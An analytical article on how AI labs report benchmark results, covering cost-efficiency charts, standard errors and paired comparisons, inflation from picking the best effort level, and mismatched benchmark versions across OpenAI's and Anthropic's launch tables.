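Anthropic relied heavily on cost charts when it launched Opus 5 in July 2026. Claude Fast's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a post from a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, counts nine charts of score against dollars, with a curve for each model across its effort levels. It describes the horizontal axis as dollars per task, but its readings for one benchmark of office work are about $1,500 and $1,700, which must be for the whole test. The Decoder likewise labels the ARC-AGI-3 chart as total evaluation cost. Mixing the two units doesn't affect the ranking within a chart, but a reader who compares costs between charts could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

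Anthropic's claims from the charts also use different measures. Anthropic says in its launch report that Opus 5 surpasses Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0 "at just over a third of the cost". Claude Fast reads the chart as showing that Opus 5's best result cost just over half as much as Fable 5's, at about $25 against $47. Both can be right, because Anthropic is comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score, and Opus 5 evidently passed Fable 5's 66.1% at a cheaper setting than the one that gave its own best result.

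On Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks, the chart and the score table come from different runs. The chart shows Anthropic's internal run, while the summary table in the system card uses an evaluation by Harbor:

| Model | Harbor's evaluation | Anthropic's internal run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 43.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 33.7% |
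| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 18.7% |

Sol did better in Anthropic's internal run, where it ran on the same simple harness as the Claude models, than in Harbor's, where it ran on OpenAI's own Codex. The internal run therefore helped the competitor, although such runs are a reason for suspicion. Opus 5 leads Sol by 6.9 points in the internal run and 8.9 in Harbor's. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance is true in both runs.

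The comparison with Fable 5 is harder to interpret. The chart's footnote discloses the fallback to Opus 4.8, but only the system card gives its frequency. The filters were triggered on 26% of Fable 5's attempts, compared with 4% of Opus 5's. If those attempts succeeded as often as Opus 4.8 did overall, Fable 5 would have scored about 39% on the rest and Opus 5 about 45%. Opus 5 would still lead, but by 6 or 7 points instead of nearly 11. This is a rough estimate, because the filtered tasks may have been unusually hard or easy.

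Other charts in the system card mix billed and estimated costs. For Opus 5, Anthropic plots the amount billed for the runs. For the other models, it uses bills where it has them and otherwise estimates how much of the input came from the cache. Since caching can cut a bill by more than half, a poor estimate could shift a whole curve noticeably to one side, even on a logarithmic axis.

For BrowseComp, the web research test, the card includes two similar-looking charts. In one, Anthropic raises the token budget from 1 million to 10 million, and in the other, it fixes the budget at 10 million and varies the effort level. In the budget chart, Opus 5 ran with an effort configuration that Anthropic hadn't released, while the other models ran at max effort. Customers can't buy that configuration, so the Opus 5 curve is evidence of what the model can do but a poor guide to what they will pay.

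Anthropic also ran BrowseComp with teams of agents. A team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent, and finished 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a 10-million-token budget. Plotting score against time shows the teams scoring higher and finishing sooner, but plotting score against dollars puts them higher and further to the right, because more agents cost more. A single agent can therefore be on the cost frontier but far from the time frontier.

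### When more effort lowers the score

Opus 5 scores highest on FrontierCode's main set at medium effort, with 53.4%, and its score declines above high effort. A customer who chose a more expensive setting than medium, such as max, for this kind of work would therefore pay more for a worse result.

Anthropic says that at higher effort Opus 5 tends to change more code than the task requires, and the benchmark penalises unnecessary edits. Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of FrontierCode's developers, gave The Decoder's readers the same explanation, with an example. At low effort, Opus 5 fixed a problem by changing one character. At xhigh effort, it made the fix and also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

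The penalty fits the benchmark's purpose. Lu and colleagues designed FrontierCode to test whether a project's maintainer would accept the code, and maintainers generally don't want to review 34 extra lines for a one-character fix. Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the task recovered the lost performance on most of the affected tasks, and concludes that the problem isn't primarily a limitation of the model. That is fair as a claim about ability, but customers who don't know about the problem won't add the instruction and will get the extra edits. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the scores without the instruction.

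The explanation doesn't apply to every falling curve. The Decoder uses it to explain why Opus 5 drops at max on Frontier-Bench and on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, but Lee was talking about FrontierCode. On Frontier-Bench, the score falls from 44.4% at xhigh to 43% at max, a difference of about five of 370 attempts, which Anthropic considers noise. Sometimes extra effort no longer raises the score. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize measured 97.5% for Opus 5 at both high and max.

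A table that lists only each model's best effort level leaves all of this out. Opus 5's 53.4% on FrontierCode is almost identical to Fable 5's 53.5%, and a customer can't tell from those two scores that turning the effort up is a bad idea.

### OpenAI's claim to most of the frontier

A week after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told business customers that, with Astra, it "occupies the majority of the cost-efficiency frontier" on evaluations of professional work and coding. It named Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index as examples.

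Artificial Analysis' first account of Astra, which OODA Loop summarised, was less favourable because higher prices outweighed the token savings on the Intelligence Index. But by September 9, using a revised index, Artificial Analysis reported that every Astra effort level was on the frontier, from low at $0.82 per task to max at $3.26, and that Astra occupied "much of" it.

Artificial Analysis's description supports OpenAI's claim but doesn't quite confirm it, because "much of" may be less than a majority. But Artificial Analysis was describing only Astra, while OpenAI was counting all of its models, including the cheaper ones, so the claim could be true even if Astra held less than half.

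Neither company says how it measures a share of the frontier, and the result depends heavily on the method. In the invented example, A holds two of the three frontier points, or 67%. With the crossing at $3.17, A also holds 67% of the frontier's width on a logarithmic axis, but only 36% of its width in dollars. Measured by the range of scores, A's share is 52%. Either developer could therefore honestly claim a majority by choosing a method that favors its model.

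On the Intelligence Index, Astra's most expensive effort level costs four times as much as its cheapest. If the cheapest model on the frontier cost 5 cents per task, Astra's cheapest level would cost 16 times as much as that model. Astra's levels would then span about a third of the frontier on a logarithmic cost axis and about three quarters on a linear one. Measuring a lab's share of the frontier by counting points favours whichever lab has tested the most effort levels.

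The evidence for coding also supports OpenAI's claims, but it is less complete. Artificial Analysis put Astra at max effort on the cost frontier of its Coding Agent Index and measured a clear lead for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But its account includes no separate cost for Terminal-Bench, so readers can't use it to confirm OpenAI's claim about the cost frontier on that benchmark.

OpenAI's share of the frontier could also change without any new model. If Sol held part of the frontier and its promotional price ended, its points would move right and another company's model might take their place. Readers could have checked OpenAI's claim if OpenAI had included the date, the models it compared, the price list and how it measured a majority.

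## Stating how uncertain a score is

A half-point difference in score puts Fable 5 on the cost-efficiency frontier of Cursor's coding benchmark. Whether a second test would show a gap like that again depends on how much luck affected the scores. Some of the luck comes from the tasks, because the benchmark's owner could have picked an equally good set that suited the model better or worse. The rest comes from the model, which may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with the same settings.

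### The standard error

If a tester runs each of n tasks once and the model solves a fraction p of them, the standard error of the score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. For 100 tasks and a score of 50%, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

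| Tasks | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

The formula covers both kinds of luck together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them using the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance between runs

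Suppose two models each score 50% on 100 tasks. The first solves the same 50 tasks on every run, so all the noise in its score comes from the choice of tasks. The second has an even chance of solving each task, so all its noise comes from the runs. Both scores have a standard error of 5 points. Averaging four runs cuts the second model's standard error to 2.5 points but doesn't change the first's.

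Real models fall somewhere in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks. If each task is run once, variation between runs of the same task accounts for two thirds of the variance in the score. With 100 tasks, running each task five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 5 points to 3.4, but no number of runs can bring it below 2.9.

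Repeated runs are therefore no substitute for more tasks. In the invented benchmark of repair tasks, Model A scored 62% on 40 tasks with five attempts each. Treating these as 200 separate tasks gives a standard error of 3.4 points, but Miller's split between the two kinds of noise gives 5.2. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, recommends resampling whole tasks to avoid this mistake. Treating closely related questions as independent also understates the standard error. The school mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.9 points to 1.6.

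Prompts and graders also add noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical test set-ups are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

The noise a confidence interval should include depends on what the reader wants to know. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals only on the variation between runs. Those intervals would be fine for a reader who cares only about the benchmark's own tasks, but most readers want to know how a model will do on similar work.

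### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose Model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and Model B solves 52. If all the reader has is the two scores, the standard error of the 8-point lead is

√(A's standard error² + B's standard error²)

That is 7.0 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But both models faced the same tasks, and a set that happens to be easy helps them both. The tester can remove much of this shared luck with a paired comparison, which looks only at the tasks where the models' results differ. If A alone solves a tasks and B alone solves b, then

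standard error of the lead = √(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

The same two scores can come from very different results:

| | Models that mostly agree | Models that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 50 | 30 |
| Only A solves | 10 | 30 |
| Only B solves | 2 | 22 |
| Neither solves | 38 | 18 |
| Standard error of A's lead | 3.4 points | 7.2 points |

A's lead is 2.4 standard errors in the left column, which is fairly good evidence that A is better, but only 1.1 in the right column, which is hardly any evidence. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a score table, so labs would need to publish the result for each task, or at least the standard error of each difference.

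Readers who don't have the results for each task can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared many thousands of pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a lead is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, a 2-point lead between models scoring around 50% needs about 2,400 tasks to pass the usual 95% test.

Pairing works even better with repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest convincing difference between two typical models at 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Averaging many runs as well lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

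### FrontierMath Tier 4, problem by problem

OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 imply that they were calculated on 41 problems, worth 2.4 points each. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that the tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and that Epoch calculates its scores on the 41 private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% is slightly off, since 34 correct answers out of 41 is 82.9%, but no other number of correct answers comes close.

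Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets after each score. The table below does that and adds a test of Astra's lead over each model:

| Model | Problems solved | Score (standard error) | Astra's lead | p-value of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 97.6% (2.4) | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 87.8% (5.1) | 4 problems | 0.13 or 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 83.0% (5.9) | 6 problems | 0.03 or 0.07 |
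| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 73.2% (6.9) | 10 problems | 0.002 or 0.006 |

The p-value is the chance that two equally good models would split the problems only one of them solved at least this unevenly, in either direction. Each p-value has only two possible values because Astra failed only one problem. If Fable 5.1 failed it too, Astra alone solved four problems and Fable 5.1 alone solved none. Equally good models would be equally likely to win each of those four, so the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or about 0.13. If Fable 5.1 solved the problem that Astra failed, the split is five to one in Astra's favor and the p-value is 0.22.

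So Astra's lead of almost 10 points over Fable 5.1 could be luck, by the usual threshold of 0.05. Its lead over Opus 5 is convincing either way, and its lead over Sol is borderline. Fable 5.1's two-problem lead over Sol is not evidence that it is the better model. Fable 5.1's six-problem lead over Opus 5 is statistically significant only if Opus 5 failed every problem that Fable 5.1 failed.

The standard error in the top row is also too small, because the formula works badly near 100%. It would put the upper end of Astra's interval at 102%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for extreme scores, runs from 87% to 99.6%.

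Other evidence also suggests that Astra is unusually strong. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. As Wang points out, nobody objects to a sample of one when a model solves an important open problem. FrontierMath problems aren't open, since their authors know the answers, but solving one that every earlier model failed to solve is still better evidence than solving one that most models can.

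A model can get the same score in two runs while solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on an older, 48-problem version of the tier, but only four of the problems were the same.

A standard error also measures only random variation. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. If that helps its models score higher, running the benchmark more times won't reveal the advantage.

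### Why the best of several results is too high

OpenAI's rule of publishing the best score at any effort level inflates scores by an amount that a tester can estimate. If the settings are equally good and their noise is independent and follows a bell curve, then

expected highest score = true score + c × standard error between runs

The factor c is 0.56 for two settings, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

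Picking the highest of five scores inflates the result only through noise between runs, because every effort level faces the same tasks. If the tasks happen to suit the model, all five scores rise together. With 100 tasks, a score of 50% and two thirds of the variance coming from the runs, the standard error between runs is 4.1 points. The highest of the five scores is then 4.7 points too high on average, or 2.1 points if the tester averages five runs per task at each effort level.

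These figures are an upper limit. If one effort level is much better than the others, it will score highest regardless of luck, and its score will hardly be inflated. A lab can avoid the problem by using one set of runs to choose the effort level and a fresh set to measure the score.

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, corrects a more extreme form of this bias. It estimates how well 21 models could do together if each question went to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Every model answered every question ten times, across 16 benchmarks. The obvious estimate uses the highest average any model achieved on each question. But with 21 models to choose from, the highest average is often due to luck, so this estimate tends to be too high.

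One of their corrections recalculates the estimate with different numbers of runs. The estimate falls as the number of runs grows, so they fit a curve to it and extrapolate to infinitely many runs. The other correction is a statistical model in which each question has a topic and a difficulty, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. This method estimates the chances of success from all the data at once, so a lucky streak on one question has little effect.

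The uncorrected method overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average, though on BigCodeBench it gave 53.6% instead of 49.1%. Its estimates of cost were off by 37.5% on average, mostly because they made the combination look too cheap. Costs are more skewed than scores, so luck has a larger effect when someone selects the best-looking runs. A lab that picks its cheapest-looking runs for a cost plot could mislead readers more than one that picks its highest scores.

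The corrections are also uncertain. The simple form of the curve fits only with about 50 runs or more, so the researchers, who had ten, had to use a more flexible form and check it against simulated data. Their correction was also for choosing a model for each question, which is far noisier than choosing an effort level for a whole benchmark, so you can't simply subtract the 1.2% from the scores in a launch table.

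The 82% in the paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, is the reduction in errors if all 21 models make ten attempts at every question and a perfect, free judge picks out a correct answer. By the paper's figures, that costs about 55 times as much as using the best single model. Sending each question to one model reduces errors by 54%.

### A high average with unreliable answers

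A small standard error means that the tester knows the average well, but the model may still answer the same question differently a second time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants, and the Google researchers tested 18 models.

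The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of that drop occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with each additional answer. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row only 89% of the time. Errors accumulate the same way in a process with many steps, so a business automating one needs the stricter score.

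Kelly and colleagues started with only those questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

Fowler and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and consistency across their 21 models. They measured consistency by how close each model came to always solving or always failing a given question.

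### Error bars in tables and on cost plots

None of the 149 scores in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has an error bar. Vals AI gives a margin for most of its Fable 5.1 scores, and Kelly and colleagues draw 95% intervals on their main chart. These are only three publications, all from 2026, and only OpenAI's is a launch report, so they don't show how common error bars are. In 2024 Miller called error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer benchmarks and cited Meta's report on Llama 3 as a recent exception.

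Even if every score has error bars, some differences in a long table will probably look significant by chance. OpenAI's table has 27 rows that include a competitor. If Astra and its best competitor were equally good in all of them, testing each row at the 95% confidence level would produce one or two significant differences on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 75% if the rows were independent. The *evalci* library corrects for this across every comparison, including those a tester might prefer not to report. For a row with several models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to a single test of whether any of them differ.

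A cost plot needs error bars in both directions, because the average cost depends on the choice of tasks and the luck of the runs just as the score does. The tester can get both from a bootstrap:

1. Draw n tasks at random from the benchmark's n tasks, allowing repeats, and keep each task's score and cost together.
2. Calculate the average score and the average cost.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
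4. Draw a vertical bar across the middle 95% of the scores and a horizontal bar across the middle 95% of the costs.

The horizontal bar can be long. For the earlier mix of 90 tasks at $1 and 10 at $71, it runs from about $4.50 to $12.20 around the $8 average, because the number of expensive tasks varies from draw to draw. The bar should not include price changes, since they aren't due to chance.

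Overlapping error bars don't prove that two models are equally good, because separate standard errors exaggerate the uncertainty of one model's lead over the other. To compare them, the tester should run both models on the same sample of tasks and report an interval for the difference in their scores and another for the ratio of their costs.

The frontier needs its own check. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a paper on simulating social behaviour with language models, describes two errors. Testing too few settings makes a frontier look worse than it is, while running each setting too few times makes it look better, because some points are there only by luck. The paper recommends stating the number of settings and runs behind each frontier. A lab could also use the bootstrap to count how often each point stays on the frontier. The evidence that a model belongs there is much weaker if it appears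 in 55% of the draws, as Fable 5 might with its half-point lead, than if it appears in 99%.

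## Comparing models from different labs

Error bars help a reader compare two models only if both were run on the same test. Labs often use one benchmark name for different versions, tasks or scoring rules, so readers have to check that these match before they subtract one lab's score from another's. Two tables that both include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 illustrate the problem. OpenAI published one with Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic published the other with Claude Fable 5.2 that November.

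### Five benchmarks in common

OpenAI's table has 40 rows and Anthropic's covers 14 benchmarks, but only five benchmark names appear in both. In each cell below, the first score comes from OpenAI's table and the second from Anthropic's.

| Benchmark | Versions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | none stated | 41.4%, 41.4% | 31.4%, 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | none stated | 57.2%, 57.2% | 65.0%, 65.6% |
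| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.1, 0.1 | 64.6%, 68.1% | 52.6%, 52.6% |
| OSWorld, offline set | 2.0, 2.1 | 72.6%, 79.5% | none, 83.5% |
| FrontierCode | 1.1 Main, 2.0 | 53.3%, 42.8% | 50.9%, 32.4% |

Anthropic left out ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ExploitBench. Astra had scored at least 97.6% on each. All three benchmarks are close to saturation, but omitting them also let Anthropic avoid comparisons it was unlikely to win.

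The first three rows seem to use the same version in both tables. On AutomationBench, the two labs' scores match to the decimal for both models, probably because both labs copied them from Zapier, which runs the benchmark itself. If so, the second table adds no evidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1's score rose 0.6 points between September and November. Anthropic's page doesn't explain the change, but it is too small to matter here.

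In the last two rows the benchmark versions differ, and comparing scores across versions can be badly misleading. Astra's 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 is 4 points above Fable 5.2's 49.1% on version 2.0, but Astra trails by 6 points when both are scored on version 2.0. On OSWorld, Fable 5.2's 89.3% on version 2.1 is almost 17 points above Astra's 72.6% on version 2.0, but its lead is just under 10 points when both are scored on the same version.

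Readers also cannot convert scores from an old version of a benchmark to a new one by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.4 points on FrontierCode 1.1 Main and by 10.4 on version 2.0. The new tasks may suit Astra better, but the test conditions also differed. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions on the old version, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort on the new one.

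Scoring rules can differ even when two sources use the same version of a benchmark. In OpenAI's table, Claude Opus 5 scores 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a leaderboard page that also lists the top models on other benchmarks, shows Opus 5 at 44.33% on OSWorld 2.0 because it counts only tasks the model completes. OpenAI's figure also covers only the offline tasks. Astra scores 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam in OpenAI's table but has a pass rate of 34.2% on Snorkel AI's page, probably because OpenAI's figure again includes partial credit.

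CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that appears only in Anthropic's table, is the most misleading case. Anthropic lists 76.3% in the Fable 5.2 column and 61% in the Astra column. According to a footnote, each lab's scores "are based on unique tasks", so the two companies' models took different tests under one name. The scores also belong to different models from those heading the columns. The cell labels show that the first is for Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted version of Fable 5.2, and the second is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The 15-point difference is therefore not a reliable comparison of Fable 5.2 and Astra.

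That leaves ten benchmarks in Anthropic's table with a score for Astra itself. Fable 5.2 beats Astra on all ten, by margins from 2.4 points on chart reading to 35.1 points on a robotics simulation that Anthropic ran internally. The table does include some losses to other models. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench by 53.9% to 51.4%.

The GPT-6 Astra column in Anthropic's table was current for eight days. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above its predecessor on that index but level with it on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, so readers can't update Anthropic's column by raising every score a little. OpenAI's September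 table was out of date after nineteen days, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why Astra has two scores on Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from researchers' own work, such as identifying cell populations in a tumour or proving a theorem in a form that a computer can check. Both labs cite version 0.1, yet Astra's score is 64.6% in one table and 68.1% in the other. The public leaderboard helps to explain the difference:

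| Model | OpenAI's table | Anthropic's table | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.6% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not yet released | 58.7% | 63.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | not included | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | not included | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | not included | 21.4% |

Anthropic's score for Astra, 68.1%, matches the leaderboard, so Anthropic probably copied it from there. OpenAI's score, 64.6%, must come from another run. Every leaderboard score is a whole number of successes out of 210, which means three attempts at each of the 70 tasks. Astra's 68.1% is 143 successes, but no whole number out of 210 gives 64.6%. Four or five attempts per task could produce that score.

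Effort can't explain the 3.5-point gap, because the leaderboard ran Astra at max and OpenAI reports its best score at any level. The harness might explain it, since the leaderboard used Codex, while OpenAI says only that it tested in its research environment or through its developer interface. But the gap needs no special explanation, because even on identical tasks, random variation between runs gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points.

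Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% in both labs' tables but 40.0% on the leaderboard, a gap that chance can't easily explain. Anthropic's biology filters don't seem to be the main cause, because on the leaderboard Fable 5.1 did about as well in the life sciences (38.6%) as in the physical sciences (37.3%). If blocked biology requests explained most of the gap, the life sciences score should be much lower. The harness, token limits or a fault in one of the runs could be responsible, but the published information isn't enough to identify the cause.

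As a result, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 12 points in OpenAI's table, 15.5 in Anthropic's and 28 on the leaderboard. Astra leads in all three, so a reader can be fairly confident that it is better at these tasks, but can't tell by how much.

Both labs mixed sources in this row. OpenAI seems to have taken three scores from the leaderboard, including the one for its own older model. It seems to have taken Fable 5.1's score from Anthropic, whose launch report for that model gives the same 52.6%, according to Vellum. Anthropic compared a leaderboard result for Astra with results from its own runs of Claude. This didn't always favor Claude, since Opus 5.5 scores 4.6 points higher on the leaderboard than in Anthropic's table.

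The choice of source also affects later claims. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark. The new model's score is therefore 73.6% if GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%, slightly below Fable 5.2's 74.6%, or 77.1% if GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%, slightly above it. OpenAI calls the result a new high, which fits 77.1% better, and Artificial Analysis also found OpenAI in the lead in its own run of the benchmark.

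### The Evaluation Cards audit

Terminal-Bench-Science could be an unusually messy case. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem across 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations.

Most of the results came from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of records from common testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers. One model may appear there as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so software first matched up the names. It then labeled each score with the benchmark, its family, any index that includes it, the subset and the scoring rule. These labels distinguish, for example, OSWorld with partial credit from OSWorld without it.

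The audit found 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them, so readers have no second result to check those scores against. Agent benchmarks, which make up most of launch tables like Anthropic's, had the highest share of results reported only by the developer (15.1%), followed by general benchmarks (12.5%). The share for safety benchmarks was 0.8%.

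In 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the audit's threshold of 5%. The paper also gives a much lower figure of 7.2%, calculated over all of the roughly 900 model-benchmark combinations with several reporters. In most of those combinations, the reporters had probably used different subsets or scoring rules, so their scores could not be compared directly. Anyone who quotes only the 51.9% should mention that it is based on 181 cases.

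The threshold is also crude. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that it is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling variance. If the threshold means 5 percentage points, two runs of a model that scores around 50% on a 100-task benchmark would differ by more than that almost 40% of the time by chance. This assumes that two thirds of the variance comes from the runs, as in Miller's example. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a gap that size would almost certainly not be due to chance. The 51.9% therefore includes both chance differences and differences in how organisations tested.

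Readers usually can't find the cause of a difference between scores, because the settings are missing. Of the audit's 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none. Some labs may have disclosed settings in footnotes or system cards that weren't added to the repository, so the audit may understate how much they disclosed.

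According to the paper, its collection over-represents English-language benchmarks and frontier-scale models, so the findings may not hold for tests in other languages or for small models. The 98.2% also counts only reports in the repository. Prominent models such as Astra and Fable 5.1 attract more testers than most of the other 5,814 models, so their scores are probably easier to cross-check than that figure suggests.

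### What independent measurement solves

An independent evaluator can avoid many of these problems by running both models on the same version of a benchmark with the same scoring rule, but the harnesses may still differ. On the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, OpenAI's models run in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, but Google's run in the much plainer mini-SWE-agent, and at high effort instead of max. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 12.4% is therefore a weak basis for comparing Google with the other two labs.

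Evaluators also combine benchmarks into indexes, which let readers compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI fits its Epoch Capabilities Index to 59 benchmarks and publishes scores for 264 models. The index uses the method from Ho and colleagues' Rosetta Stone study, which estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model at the same time. Suppose Models X and Y have taken no test in common, and X scores 50% on one benchmark while Y scores 50% on another. If a dozen other models took both benchmarks and did much worse on the second, the second must be harder, so Y gets the higher index score.

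Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the scores so that guessing earns zero and the best possible result earns 100%. Together the two adjustments amount to

adjusted score = (score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

Rescaling a benchmark score sets random guessing to 0% and the highest possible score to 100%. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25% on average, so a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%. The first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had errors in 40% of its problems, so the highest possible score was 60%, and a score of 30% becomes 50%.

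If a model has several scores on one benchmark, Epoch AI's index uses the highest across effort levels and providers to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities. Like OpenAI's rule for its launch table, this favours models that testers ran at many effort levels. The index also omits cost.

Epoch AI runs only 13 of the index's benchmarks itself. It takes scores for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards and for 14 from the models' developers. Nearly all of those 14 are older tests such as MMLU, which the best models saturated long ago, so the labs' own figures probably have little effect on the ranking of current models. A new model needs only four scores to enter the index, so its early position may shift as more results come in.

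### An index that changed under the same two models

Artificial Analysis runs the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index itself, so all the scores come from one source. But it revises the index often, and the revisions have reversed the order of Astra and Fable 5.1 twice.

When Fable 5 came out on June 9, it scored 64.9 on an index of ten benchmarks, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. A week later came version 4.1, for which Artificial Analysis upgraded three benchmarks, removed one and gave more weight to agent tasks. On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 with better grading models, which raised scores slightly. That is the version in OpenAI's launch table, where Fable 5 has 62.1. Larger changes followed:

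| Date in 2026 | Index version | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Astra, cost per task | Fable 5.1, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 | not listed | $3.76 |
| September 9 | revised | 53 | 53 | $3.26 | $7.63 |
| November | 5 | 57 | 50 | $6.24 | $10.85 |

Fable 5.1 first led GPT-6 Astra by 4.5 points, then the two tied, and then Astra led by 7. Both models kept their names and list prices. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, an article on the small French website Le Recul, reported the first change within days and criticized other comparisons for still quoting the old result of 66 to 61.

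The November figures come from two Artificial Analysis model pages, one for Fable 5.1 from the start of the month and one for Astra from about three weeks later. Artificial Analysis could have made a small patch to its index between those dates. Each figure is for the model's best setting, which is max for Astra and xhigh for Fable 5.1. At max, Fable 5.1 scores 49.

The new mix of benchmarks is the most likely reason for Astra's lead. Version 5 includes AutomationBench, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, and Anthropic's own table shows Astra at least 10 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on all three. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of AI models, lists some of the weights, which imply that FrontierCode counts for 15% of the total. If Artificial Analysis measured the same 10.4-point gap on FrontierCode as Anthropic did, that benchmark alone would add about 1.6 points to Astra's lead.

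Costs rose because the tasks changed. Fable 5.1's cost per task almost tripled between September and November, and Astra's nearly doubled in the second half of that period. A reader who compared Fable 5.1's old $3.76 with Astra's new $6.24 would conclude that Astra costs more, although Astra was cheaper in both later versions of the index.

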